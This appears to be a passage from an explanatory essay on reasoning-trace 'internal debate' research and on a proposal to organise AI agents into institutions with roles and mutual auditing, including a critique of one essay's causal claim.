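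No one has tested whether the internal conversation replaces external debate. Researchers could give the same problems to DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, the two models Kim and colleagues used, and compare a vote with a debate that uses the same number of tokens for each model. If R1's traces already provide the benefits of a debate, debate should improve on a vote by less for R1 than for V3. The difference may be hard to detect because debate improves so little on a vote even for instruction-tuned models.

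### From conversations to institutions

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) draws much larger conclusions from the study. Evans and Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the study, and the philosopher Benjamin Bratton argue that more powerful AI will come from organising many agents and people rather than from a single vast mind. They see earlier leaps in intelligence, such as language and writing, as new ways of thinking together. In their example, a Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy.

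They compare today's reasoning traces to the transcript of a town hall meeting. They propose designing AI systems that also have the hierarchy, specialists and division of labour found in effective organisations. An agent facing a hard problem could create copies of itself, give them separate parts of the task and combine the results. A copy could do the same if its part proved too difficult.

The essay argues that institutions could help control AI agents as well as make them more capable. Developers now align models largely by training them on human feedback, which Evans and colleagues compare to a parent correcting a child. They doubt that this can work for billions of agents. Human societies rely on roles and rules, and a courtroom can function no matter who the judge is. Agents could likewise have defined roles, with some checking others. For example, a labour department's AI might audit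 a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination. People would still hold some of the roles.

The essay overstates the study when it claims that conversational structure "causally accounts for the models' accuracy advantage". In the study's own table of estimates, social behaviours account for about a quarter of the advantage, and that estimate is not causal. The proposal for institutions does not depend on this claim, though. A court separates the prosecutor from the judge because one person could not be trusted in both roles, and a single trace cannot provide that separation. Even if every voice in every trace were a figure of speech, there could still be good reasons to have one AI system audit another, provided the auditor was different enough to notice what the first system missed.

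The essay reports no experiment on agent institutions. Researchers could start by giving teams of agents the same tasks, with and without a named auditor, and counting the mistakes that get through. A team without an auditor might do worse if each agent leaves the checking to the others.
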